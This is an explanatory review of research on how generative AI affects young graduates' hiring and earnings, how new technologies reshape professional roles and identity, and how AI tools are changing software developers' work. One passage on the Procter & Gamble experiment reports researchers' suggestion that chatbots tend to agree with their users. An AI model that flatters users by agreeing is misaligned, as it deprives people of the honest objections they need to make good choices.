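Payroll records don't show what happened to people employers didn't hire. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, includes them by linking university graduation records to later employment and earnings. The researchers estimated each field of study's AI exposure from the jobs its graduates used to enter, sorted the fields into tenths by exposure, and compared successive graduating classes before and after ChatGPT's release.

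For graduates in the most exposed tenth of subjects, the chance of having a job in the quarter after graduation fell by 5 percentage points, and initial earnings fell by 13 per cent. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, compares the earnings loss to that from graduating into a severe recession. About half of the loss came from lower earnings within the industries that graduates entered, and half from moves into lower-paying industries, such as shops and restaurants. The gaps narrowed as graduates changed jobs but had not closed by the end of the study. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, points out that earnings in the most exposed group had already weakened before ChatGPT, and that the study cannot determine how much of the later decline AI caused.

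*How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, from the research organisation Economic Innovation Group, did not find young graduates working outside their field. The Census paper has stronger evidence on this point because it tracks the same people from their degree into whatever industry employs them.

An earlier Census paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026) by Lee Tucker, covers all workers aged 22 to 24, with or without a degree. In the most AI-exposed fifth of industries, compared state by state, their employment fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it is a share of a smaller workforce, so the same rate means fewer hires. For example, a firm that employs 100 young people and hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40 per cent. If it later employs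 88 and hires 35 a year, the rate is about the same, but five fewer people get a job each year.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used résumés and job advertisements and also found that fewer people were entering junior roles. Payroll, government and recruitment data therefore all suggest that hiring of young people has weakened in work that AI can do. The three sources are not independent evidence about the cause, because each study has to separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed at about the same time.

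Evidence from other countries is mixed. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, mentions similar declines in hiring in Britain, but also a large Danish study in which AI changed workers' tasks without affecting their employment, hours or earnings. In October 2026, France's central bank reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little AI exposure, which suggests that something other than AI was holding it back.

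### Other explanations

Interest rates are a plausible cause because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make expanding more expensive, and employers who stop expanding hire fewer beginners. SIEPR cites two papers, including EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, which found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT.

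Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes their estimate for the youngest workers, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity is based on pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how much higher rates affected office work. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment.

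Technology companies also hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, then cut back. A change in US tax law raised their costs from 2022 by preventing them from immediately deducting all their spending on software development. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, and also when they exclude computing occupations, which suggests that neither the overhiring nor the tax change is the main cause.

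The pandemic may have distorted the comparison more widely. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home, so some later decline was likely. Among the youngest workers, the most exposed fifth gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022. The other 17 came later and left young workers in exposed occupations well below their pre-pandemic position. A correction to pandemic hiring should have stopped at the old level, but a longer decline that began before ChatGPT could have continued past it.

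Remote work is harder to rule out. Beginners learn partly by sitting near people who know more, so employers whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who need less teaching. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that adjusting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior employment. In the ADP data, a similar adjustment reduces the youngest workers' shortfall only from about 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a gap in occupations that generally can't be done from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. They have not fully explained why the two datasets give different results.

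Adjusting for education makes the most difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates, as in the right-hand column of the table above, halves the youngest workers' shortfall. The remaining shortfall is only weakly distinguishable from chance, though it is still about twice that of workers aged 26 to 30. Perhaps something other than AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, made recent graduates less attractive to employers. But if AI replaces the knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two columns as the ends of a range.

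The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed work. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources gave similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between them came from education, health and public administration. The decline therefore looks well supported in white-collar industries, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19 per cent figure to all young Americans.

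Unemployment figures are less alarming than hiring figures. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees, though it found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that offer more remote work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market, because unemployment has risen for young workers with and without degrees.

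These results are compatible with the Census findings. A computer science graduate who takes a restaurant job still counts as employed. The worst losses affect one tenth of subjects, so they would be hard to detect in the average for all graduates. The general rise in youth unemployment does suggest that much of young people's difficulty has nothing to do with AI.

AI probably explains part of the gap, and more of its recent growth than of its beginning. SIEPR notes that AI models could do little in 2022, and that, with extra controls in an earlier version of the ADP study, young people's employment did not fall notably until 2024. By then the models were better and more firms were using them. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) also concludes that AI has reduced demand for some positions. The gap is widest in the states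 where people use Claude most, which fits this explanation, although those states may differ in other ways. Nobody has yet reliably estimated how much of the gap AI explains.

### Has AI reversed the earlier pattern?

AI seems to have reversed the earlier pattern, judging by a comparison of Kogan and colleagues' results with the ADP data. Earlier technologies that complemented people's work helped newcomers at the expense of experienced workers, while automation hurt workers of all ages. With AI, complementary uses are associated with slightly better employment for older workers, and automation seems to hurt mainly the young.

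The two studies measure different things, however. Kogan and colleagues followed individuals and included the earnings of those who lost their jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted the workers in each age group each month. If a 50-year-old developer lost a job and a firm in the sample hired another 50-year-old, the headcount would not change, even if the first developer never earned as much again. Kogan and colleagues could also follow workers for a decade, whereas the ADP data cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release.

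Pay shows faint signs of the older pattern. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay has grown more slowly in AI-exposed jobs, and not only for the young. The difference is small, but ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed occupations. If an experienced worker's bonus halved, these figures would not show the loss.

Telephone companies also hired far fewer beginners after they introduced dialling. But the young women who might once have become operators mostly found other work at similar pay, whereas the earnings of graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects fell by 13 per cent.

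One reason may be that a young woman in 1925 had not spent years training to be an operator, whereas a computer science graduate has usually spent about four years learning to program. In this respect, graduates resemble the experienced workers in Kogan and colleagues' study, who had also built up knowledge that a new technology made less valuable. The kind of knowledge that loses value may have changed, however. Cloud computing made experience with particular servers less useful, while AI seems to be reducing the value of what people learn from courses and textbooks.

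This would also explain the apparent contradiction in research on AI at work that AI can help beginners already in work the most and still leave fewer jobs for beginners. SIEPR describes a study of a large call centre, where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent on average and by 30 per cent among novices, but did not improve the performance of the most skilled agents. A tool like this closes much of the gap between beginners and experts, which should make beginners better value for employers. But if 10 novices can resolve as many problems as 13 used to, an employer with a fixed number of customers needs fewer novices. If the assistant can then answer the simple questions alone, the employer may not need any.

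### How beginners learn if AI does the simple tasks

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger observe that people in many white-collar jobs start with mundane tasks that still take some thought. A junior lawyer checks contracts for missing clauses, and a junior programmer fixes small faults. The employer gets useful work, and the beginner learns what normal contracts or programs look like, which later helps them recognise unusual ones.

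This arrangement works because the simple tasks help pay for the training. Suppose a junior costs a firm $60,000 a year and produces routine drafts worth $50,000. The firm is spending $10,000 a year to train someone who may become a valuable senior employee. If AI can produce the same drafts for $5,000, the junior's drafts are worth no more than that to the firm, and the cost of training rises to $55,000 a year. If the junior then leaves for a competitor, the competitor gets the benefit. Each firm would do better to hire people trained elsewhere, but if every firm does this, no juniors get trained.

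AI could replace some of the lost teaching, since a beginner can ask it as many questions as they like without taking up a colleague's time. But beginners lack the judgement to know when to trust its answers. SIEPR describes an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant. The less skilled ones had lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they more often followed generic advice that was wrong for their business. The better performers picked out suggestions that suited their circumstances.

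Employers could pay juniors to practise instead of relying on them to learn through cheap, simple work. Juniors might, for example, solve a problem before seeing the AI's solution, or review its work alongside a senior colleague. Firms would lose the income that simple tasks used to bring in, so they might offer lower starting pay, ask juniors to stay for a fixed period or seek public subsidies. There is little sign of lower starting pay so far, as pay showed no obvious relationship with AI exposure among the young people whom firms in the ADP sample did hire.

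A shortage of experienced workers would take years to appear. Most people aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 will be in their late twenties by 2030, when employers will want staff with several years' experience. Undergraduate computer science enrolment was also 8.4 per cent lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier, according to Gioino. The drop should reduce competition for the remaining junior jobs, but it will leave employers with fewer people to train if they start hiring beginners again.

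## How do new technologies change professional roles and identity?

Workers can keep their job and pay but still lose the part of the work they were proudest of. Well before generative AI, organisational researchers had found that similar machines could lead to quite different roles, and that the same change could feel like a loss to one group and a promotion to another.

### Two hospitals and the same kind of scanner

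In a study published in 1986, Stephen Barley observed two Massachusetts hospitals as they introduced CT scanners, which use X-rays and computing to make cross-sectional images of the body. He began months before the scanners arrived, according to Talking About Organizations' *Institution and action*, so he knew how the staff normally behaved. He stayed for nearly nine months after the scanners came into use.

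In both hospitals, technologists operated the imaging machines and radiologists, who are doctors, interpreted the images and had higher standing. CT scanning disturbed this arrangement because running the scanner took new knowledge that the radiologists didn't always have. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells what happened in detail.

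The hospital Barley called Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and added two technologists who did not. The radiologist often explained why he wanted a scan done a certain way, and the technologists explained their own choices. By the end of the third week they were solving problems together. Then five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the scanning area, and the technologists had to teach their superiors without appearing to. These radiologists asked the technologists about signs of disease, which radiologists were supposed to know about, and blamed them for equipment faults. To avoid these awkward encounters, the radiologists withdrew to their office, and the technologists made routine scanning decisions on their own.

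At Urban, the other hospital, the doctors started out knowing more about the scanner than the technologists did. The hospital recruited an experienced radiologist to work with one of its own who had kept up with the research, and transferred eight technologists from X-ray and other imaging. The doctors gave orders, usually without explaining them, sometimes contradicted their own orders, and took over the controls. The technologists saw no pattern in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next, and the doctors concluded that they weren't trying to learn. After four weeks, the doctors stayed out of the scanning area to encourage independence. The technologists followed them to their office with questions and got derisive answers, and two weeks later the doctors returned to the scanner.

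Urban eventually moved out the four technologists whom the doctors considered least competent, and radiologists new to CT began rotating through. A similar rotation had driven Suburban's doctors away from the machine, but Urban's new doctors asked for help, and doctors and technologists began giving each other directions. Even so, Urban's doctors kept more control than Suburban's throughout the 37 weeks that Barley observed.

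In Black and colleagues' account, Suburban's technologists sometimes offered interpretations, but the radiologists still produced the diagnoses. Talking About Organizations therefore seems to overstate the change when it describes the technologists as practically doing the diagnosis. The radiologists kept their central task but lost some authority over how scans were made, and they could no longer assume that they knew more than the person operating the scanner.

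The different results at the two hospitals refute the idea that a scanner determines how people work together, but two cases are too few to establish why the results differed. Barley suspected that the distribution of expertise explained the difference. Black and colleagues built a simulation of this idea, in which doctors and technologists gain knowledge by using the machine. In their model, the benefits come fastest when neither group knows far more than the other about operating it. That fits the cooperative first weeks at Suburban and the last phase at Urban. But they built the model from Barley's observations, so the fit is not an independent test.

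Researchers in this field now broadly share Barley's view. In a 2010 review, he and Leonardi report that most people who study how organisations put technology into use think change emerges from how people respond to a technology's possibilities and limits, and to each other. These researchers disagree about which of those responses matter most.

In 1990, Barley proposed that a new machine changes work in three stages. It first affects the parts of a role that don't involve other people, such as tasks and skills. Those changes then affect relationships, including who asks whom for help, and the altered relationships change the wider network of contacts across the organisation. He illustrated the theory with observations and data on social ties from two radiology departments, comparing older equipment with computerised equipment.

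All three kinds of change occurred at the British university that moved its email to the cloud. Its administrators stopped maintaining mail servers, came to rely on Microsoft when something broke, and worked more closely with other support teams. Nobody recorded the order of these changes, so the example fits Barley's sequence but can't confirm it. If the sequence is right, a survey of tasks soon after a technology arrives will capture the earliest effects but miss most of the later changes in who depends on whom.

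### Trying out a new professional self

Changes in a role are fairly easy to observe because colleagues start to treat each other differently, but professional identity is harder to study. Much of the basic research on it concerned people entering or advancing in a profession, with no new technology involved.

Pratt, Rock and Kaufmann, in *Socialization, Multiple Identities, and Identity Customization*, followed first-year medical residents in surgery, primary care and radiology. They use the term "work-identity integrity" for a match between someone's work and their idea of who they are as a professional. A new surgeon, for example, might think of herself as someone who operates but spend most nights on paperwork and ward rounds. She has little power to change the work, so she may have to revise her idea of what being a surgeon involves, a process known as identity work.

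*Provisional Selves* (Ibarra, 1999) shows how people adapt to a new professional role. In 1994, Ibarra interviewed 34 junior management consultants and investment bankers who were moving from analysis and project management to advising clients. They had to seem credible to clients, many of whom were older, before they felt credible themselves. Ibarra calls the personas they tried out in the meantime "provisional selves".

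Of the 34 participants, 31 described watching senior colleagues to learn what a convincing adviser looks like. Twenty-two described experimenting with their own image. Some copied one person's entire style, some borrowed traits from several people, and others tried to stay close to their usual manner. Twenty-eight described judging the results by clients' or colleagues' reactions, or by whether the new manner felt like their own. One consultant copied a colleague who was excellent with clients but came to find his style "insincere and manipulative". *Identity work and play* calls this provisional testing of possible future selves "identity play".

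For the junior consultants and bankers Ibarra studied, the hardest adjustment was accepting that the skill that had got them hired was no longer enough. A senior member of the consulting firm told Ibarra that juniors expected clients to value their analysis and found it hard to accept that clients also wanted a friend. People whose expertise a machine has made less valuable face a similar adjustment, but without the promotion that the consultants and bankers were working towards. They also can't copy people who have already made the same move, as the consultants and bankers could, because when a technology is new, nobody in the profession has yet worked out what a successful practitioner looks like. Ibarra also assumes that professional identity is easier to change early in a career, in which case experienced workers would find it harder to adjust to a new technology.

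*Under Threat* (Petriglieri, 2011) defines an identity threat as an experience that a person judges to indicate "potential harm to the value, meanings, or enactment of an identity", so not every mismatch is a threat. Suppose software starts reading X-rays. A radiologist may fear for the value of her identity if other doctors stop respecting her skill, for its meaning if "radiologist" comes to mean someone who checks a computer's work, or for its enactment if she no longer gets to read images.

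Petriglieri divides the responses into two groups:

- **Protecting the identity.** People may criticise whoever or whatever threatens it, conceal it, or emphasise what is special about it.
- **Restructuring the identity.** People may make it less important to them, change what it means, or give it up.

*Exploring the social identity threat response framework* tested this scheme on 84 personal narratives. It found initial support for the scheme and identified three responses missing from it: taking constructive action, ignoring the threat and seeking help.

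Identity threat depends by definition on a person's judgement, so the same event can threaten one colleague but not another. Heather Vough, who has developed a questionnaire for measuring such threats, makes this point in George Mason University's *What happens when you can’t be yourself at work* (2023). She also warns managers to expect waves of them when an organisation is changing.

### Librarians and internet search

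Search engines find answers to people's questions, a task librarians regarded as central to their profession. Nelson and Irwin (2014), in *Defining What We Do-All Over Again*, traced the profession's reaction through 22 years of library journals. They read 199 articles about the internet that American librarians had written for one another, according to the University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves* (2013).

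At first, librarians dismissed internet search as a niche technology that would not spread. That view became hard to defend as more than 70 search engines appeared between 1989 and 2011. Librarians then conceded that search engines could handle simple questions, but presented themselves as the people to consult about complicated ones.

In the next stage, librarians adopted the technology themselves. The University of Oregon's *Learning to Love the Internet* describes them teaching and promoting search tools, and some worked with technology firms. Librarians had hoped to contribute their expertise to the search companies, but the companies proceeded independently. Finally, librarians helped develop search tools for scholarly work and for their own collections. By then they had also changed how they described their job, from being the knowledgeable person with the best answer to connecting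 people with useful material and helping them interpret it.

Nelson and Irwin argue that librarians' knowledge of online search made it harder, rather than easier, for them to see the potential of search engines, which they call a "paradox of expertise". Many librarians had built searchable online databases of their own collections. An expert in catalogue searching could easily see what was wrong with a page of loosely relevant links, but might not notice that most people would be satisfied with it.

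Librarians' early reactions match Petriglieri's protective responses, since they first belittled the technology and then stressed what made them special. Their later reactions changed what being a librarian meant. This took about two decades, and journals from the first years show librarians in denial.

The journals record what librarians said in public. Those who lost their posts or left for other work probably wrote few of the articles, and many who stayed never wrote one. Redefining the work also did not settle librarians' status. *Ask a Professional* (2018) describes them as in a "chronic struggle" for professional standing, and finds that the profession's own language can make some threats harder to deal with. Workers in some other occupations could not save their jobs by redefining them. The University of Oregon's account mentions lift operators, street-lamp lighters and the people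 who reset bowling pins.

### Loan consultants and an AI system they could not overrule

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a more abrupt change at a large German banking group. In 2017 the group adopted a fully automated version of a system for deciding on personal loans of up to $100,000. The system used past customers' behaviour to predict who would repay and adjusted its criteria as new data came in, but it was not generative AI.

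The bank had several reasons to automate. Online competitors were cheaper and approved loans faster. The bank also had too many front-desk staff and too few qualified loan consultants, and its managers blamed high default rates on consultants' subjective judgements.

Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with an invented customer, Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. Under the old process, he explains his plans to Sarah, a consultant who has known him for years. She sees that he is sometimes overdrawn and owes money to another bank, but she trusts him, approves the loan and sets the terms. This takes nearly four weeks. Under the new process, Sarah types his details into a system, which rejects him within minutes because of his debts and gives her a script for explaining the decision. Tim offers to pay a higher interest rate, but Sarah has no way to accept.

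In 2019 the researchers interviewed 39 consultants and 14 managers at the bank, and 11 people at the company that supplied the software. The consultants' views differed depending on whether they had made lending decisions before the system arrived.

Those who had done so described their former selves as "creative artists" and "problem solvers". One said being a consultant had felt something like being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. Becoming a consultant had required special training and long experience. Now many felt like data entry assistants. One said the work consisted of collecting customers' details and typing them in, which "anyone can do". They also had to deliver rejections they disagreed with and could not explain, because the bank's staff had no access to the system's reasoning.

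The newer consultants had mostly come from the front desk, where they had greeted customers and filled in transfer forms. They now had the same job title and duties as the experienced group, and they enjoyed the work. One said the system made the decision, "and thus you can't actually make mistakes". To this group, being a consultant meant guiding a customer through the process, which they could still do with the system in place.

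The experienced consultants tried to protect their old identity. They used the system's alerts to contact customers who were borrowing elsewhere and offer to combine their debts. They moved the conversation towards savings plans, insurance and other products on which they could still give advice. They also stressed their superiority to the newcomers, who one consultant said would be "helpless" if the system went offline.

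Some also falsified data. They worked out by trial and error which entries affected the result, then changed those entries for customers they liked. One described changing a customer's time in Germany from one year to two, which could turn a rejection into an approval. The software company used pattern detection to find such changes. It tolerated occasional cases but intervened when it found a cluster in one branch.

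The newer consultants strengthened their professional identity in three ways. When the system rejected a customer, they referred the customer to the system's decision, which spared them an argument. They used the system's illustrations and scripts to give advice they could not have composed themselves. They also asked the software company's staff for help through a live chat, so their experienced colleagues didn't find out what they didn't know.

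Autor and Thompson's rule about expertise fits part of this case. Software took over the expert task, and people with less training could then enter the occupation. The rule also predicts lower pay, but Strich and colleagues don't report wages. They note that German labour law often prevents employers from dismissing or downgrading people whose tasks a machine has taken over, so the experienced consultants kept their jobs. Unemployment therefore can't explain their distress, which makes the case useful for studying changes in identity separately from job loss.

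The contrast between the two groups may partly have other explanations. Most of the newer consultants had just moved up from a less prestigious job, and people tend to like a change that got them promoted. The experienced consultants were describing their old job from memory, after losing the best part of it, and may have remembered it as better than it was. The researchers couldn't check either possibility because they interviewed people at only one point in time.

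### When a technology becomes a threat

These cases suggest three conditions that make a technology threatening to a profession. It takes over the task by which members define themselves, it removes their discretion, or it lets outsiders do the work. The groups studied met them to different degrees:

| Group | Lost the defining task? | Lost discretion? | Could outsiders now do the work? | Reaction |
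|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban's radiologists | No, they still diagnosed | Partly, over how to make scans | Partly, as technologists ran the scanner alone | Hostility, then withdrawal |
| Librarians | Partly, starting with simple questions | No | Yes, anyone could search | Dismissal, then redefinition |
| Experienced loan consultants | Yes | Yes, over decisions and terms | Yes, front-desk staff could | Sense of demotion, workarounds |
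| Newer loan consultants | No, they had never decided on loans | Little to lose | They were the outsiders | Pride in a better job |

Suburban's radiologists show that people can feel threatened even when they keep their central task. It hurt them to be less competent than a subordinate in front of other people. The French IT managers who disliked other departments buying cloud software were in a comparable position, because they stood to lose control over those purchases.

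Opening a profession's work to outsiders is probably worse for its members when it removes a difference in rank. Strich and colleagues cite research by Mishra and co-authors on electronic health records, which opened some of doctors' work to nurses. The nurses gained responsibilities but did not become doctors. At the bank, however, former front-desk staff got the same title as people who had trained for years, so the title no longer indicated expertise.

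Discretion over how they use a technology may matter most in whether professionals recover their sense of identity. Librarians could experiment with search engines, teach people to use them and build their own, and in doing so they came to a new understanding of their purpose. Strich and colleagues argue that the loan consultants could not do the same because they had no way to influence or overrule their system. They also cite a study by Nach in which doctors and nurses adapted their identities to a records system according to how much control they had over it. However, the evidence on librarians covers 22 years, while the bank interviews took place about two years after full automation, and librarians had not redefined their role two years into internet search either.

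Employers decide much of how a new technology changes professional roles. The German bank had used an earlier version of the same supplier's software that only made recommendations, which consultants could change or ignore. The software's ability to assess a loan didn't oblige the bank to take that choice away from them. Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring found that accountancy and law firms deliberately made room for machine learning in professionals' work while dealing with the professionals' objections to it.

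The three conditions are a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has tested them beyond the cases that suggested them. At the bank all three began at the same time, so researchers cannot use the interviews to separate their effects. They would need to study a workplace where, say, software makes the decisions but outsiders still cannot do the job.

Case studies like these are good at uncovering behaviour that nobody thought to ask about in a questionnaire, such as technologists secretly teaching doctors or consultants falsifying a customer's length of residence, but they can't establish how common it is. Researchers also tend to choose sites where something interesting is happening, so workplaces that adopted a new system with little trouble are probably underrepresented.

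The cases also lack a common scale for ranking technologies. One study describes a radiologist's hostility and another describes a consultant's wounded self-esteem, which are not measures of the same thing. Researchers could create a common scale by giving a questionnaire such as Vough's to the same workers before and after a change, and to similar workers whose employers had not yet made it. That questionnaire came too late for cloud computing, because many employers had moved their servers long before 2023.

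## Is generative AI changing roles and professional identity more than cloud computing did?

Generative AI is probably changing roles in more occupations than cloud computing did, and in software it is taking over the task that many developers value most. It is much less certain that AI disturbs people's sense of their profession more than the cloud did, because researchers are asking developers about AI as the change happens, but hardly anyone asked system administrators how they felt about the move to the cloud.

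### Doing a colleague's kind of work

AI can change roles by giving people skills they used to rely on colleagues for. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. New products there usually begin with very small teams that combine commercial staff with research and development staff. Senior managers told the researchers that the two groups had different cultures and struggled to find time to meet.

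The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 employees, who each spent a day in mid-2024 working on a real problem from their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair of one commercial and one technical employee, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Expert judges scored each proposal's quality and how technical it was, without knowing which arrangement had produced it.

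When people worked alone without AI, commercial staff proposed mostly commercial ideas and technical staff mostly technical ones. That difference disappeared among people working alone with AI, and their proposals were about 9.6 per cent better than those of people working alone without it. Compared with the same group, pairs without AI did 6.3 per cent better and pairs with AI 10.2 per cent better. Employees who rarely developed new products did about as well alone with AI as teams that included someone who regularly did.

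Judging by these results, a commercial manager no longer needs a technical colleague to produce a balanced first proposal. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of the improvement among people working alone came from AI providing something a human partner would have provided, though they call this figure indicative.

It is less clear whether either group learned the other's skills. In many final proposals, AI had written more than three quarters of the sentences, so the two groups' ideas may have converged because the same software had drafted them. Pairs without AI also seemed better at choosing between ideas. Everyone had to draft five ideas and develop one, and these pairs picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for individuals and pairs who used the chatbot. The researchers suggest that colleagues raise objections, whereas chatbots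 tend to agree with their users.

The experiment lasted one day, most partners barely knew each other, and the employees had enrolled partly to learn about AI. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the researchers' institute at Harvard, and one of the researchers had earlier been a paid consultant to the company. The experiment is still good evidence that AI can remove one reason for two professions to consult each other, but it was too short to show whether the company's teams changed afterwards.

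### Engineers at an AI company

Anthropic's engineers have used AI far more heavily than the staff at Procter & Gamble. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of work with its coding tool, Claude Code. Respondents said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. But more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, because the rest needed supervision and checking.

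Many Anthropic employees had started doing work that others used to do. Backend engineers, who write the parts of a program that users never see, were building user interfaces. One built an interface good enough to surprise the company's designers, and told them, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." Staff in non-technical jobs also used Claude Code, about half of the time to fix errors. Anthropic concluded that everyone was becoming more "full-stack", the engineers' term for being able to work on every part of a program.

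Interviewees also described a move from writing code to managing AI agents. One estimated that at least 70 per cent of the job was now reviewing and revising code. Employees now first asked Claude the questions they once took to colleagues, and one estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of their questions went to Claude. About half reported no change in how their teams worked together. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked for help less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster from Claude.

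The company's later figures suggest that the change has gone much further. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 average. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March, although none of the work was fully autonomous.

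A 45-fold increase also casts doubt on the idea that developers' role will become reviewing code. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, they would now contribute 4,500. Nobody could carefully read that much, which is more than nine lines a minute over an eight-hour day. Some of the checking must have passed to automated tests or other AI systems, with people looking closely only at the most important parts.

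Anthropic studied its own product, and it benefits commercially if readers think Claude is powerful. The 2025 survey was not anonymous, so staff had a reason to sound positive. That makes their complaints more convincing than their enthusiasm. They also had early access to the best tools, so the study is better evidence of how roles change when people use AI very heavily than of what is happening in most offices. Job advertisements could show whether other employers are merging or renaming roles in the same way, but as with the cloud, it would be hard to tell a new job from an old one with a new title.

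### Becoming a tester or becoming a manager

Checking an AI model's work might raise or lower a developer's standing. Jorge Melegati argues in *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* that developers may increasingly become testers. For example, a developer may write a test and have an AI model generate code until the code passes. In "vibe coding", the developer describes the desired program to a chatbot in ordinary language and then spends much of the time inspecting the result.

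Testing has less prestige than programming. Melegati cites a survey in which 220 software professionals in India, Canada, Cuba and China gave their reasons for and against a career in testing. One major drawback they named was that colleagues see the tester as "a second-class citizen" who has no part in decisions, takes the blame for poor quality and struggles for recognition. Other research found that developers regard testing as mundane. Developers who looked down on testers might find it painful to become testers themselves.

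But testers' low standing may have more to do with their place in the organisation than with the work of checking. Melegati also discusses software architects, who decide how a system fits together and lead the people who build it, and whose colleagues regard them as leaders. Developers have more in common with architects than with testers if they choose what to build, judge the AI model's design and can reject it. When a manager expects them to approve whatever the model produces quickly, their position is closer to that of the German loan consultants who felt like data entry assistants.

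Developers describe both situations. Some developers in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* felt like "prompt monkeys" and worried about having to answer for code they did not fully understand. Their employers tended to trust the tools by default, without clear rules, which left individuals to take the blame if something went wrong. Some engineers at Anthropic, however, said they could now think about the product and its users instead of the code. Melegati's paper is a research plan, so it has no data on how often developers' standing has risen or fallen.

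### What developers say they have lost

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) reports a survey of 48 people who program with AI, conducted between June and September 2026. The respondents were 33 software engineers, nine students and six researchers or teachers. They rated the same 26 statements twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

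| Statement (shortened) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I have control over the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I enter deep focus, where time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| I talk through technical problems with peers | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
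| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |
| I write large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 |

The differences are too large to put down to chance in all but the last two rows. Mali and colleagues suggest that deep focus suffers because an AI tool may work on an instruction for minutes or hours, so the developer turns to something else and has to come back later.

The last row is hard to reconcile with the figures from Anthropic. If AI writes most of the code, developers should report writing less of it themselves. Perhaps many of the respondents use AI less than Anthropic's engineers do. The survey also never defined "programming with AI", so some respondents may have had in mind a tool that completes a line, and others an agent that builds a whole feature. Some may also have counted code they asked AI to write as code they wrote.

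Experienced programmers reported bigger changes. The researchers reversed the scores for negative statements, so that a lower score always meant a less favourable experience, and averaged each person's scores across all 26 statements. The average was 0.64 points lower with AI than without for the 34 people with at least five years' experience, and 0.92 points lower for the eight who had programmed for more than 15 years. For the 14 people with less than five years' experience, it was only 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance.

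Nostalgia may explain some of this, because people gave both ratings side by side and experienced programmers may remember the years before AI as better than they were. Nine other respondents, who had never programmed with AI, expected a larger fall (1.27 points) than users reported. For example, they expected to write much less original code, but users reported no such drop. These respondents may have avoided AI because they already disliked it. The sample is also small, and almost all the students were in the less experienced group, so age, job and experience are hard to separate.

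Less experienced developers may have nothing to compare AI with. Of the 14 in the survey, 12 had spent two years or less programming without it. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a junior engineer said that AI had been around for their whole career, adding "I don't really have a point of comparison". A questionnaire about what has changed will miss any unease among people who have experienced no change.

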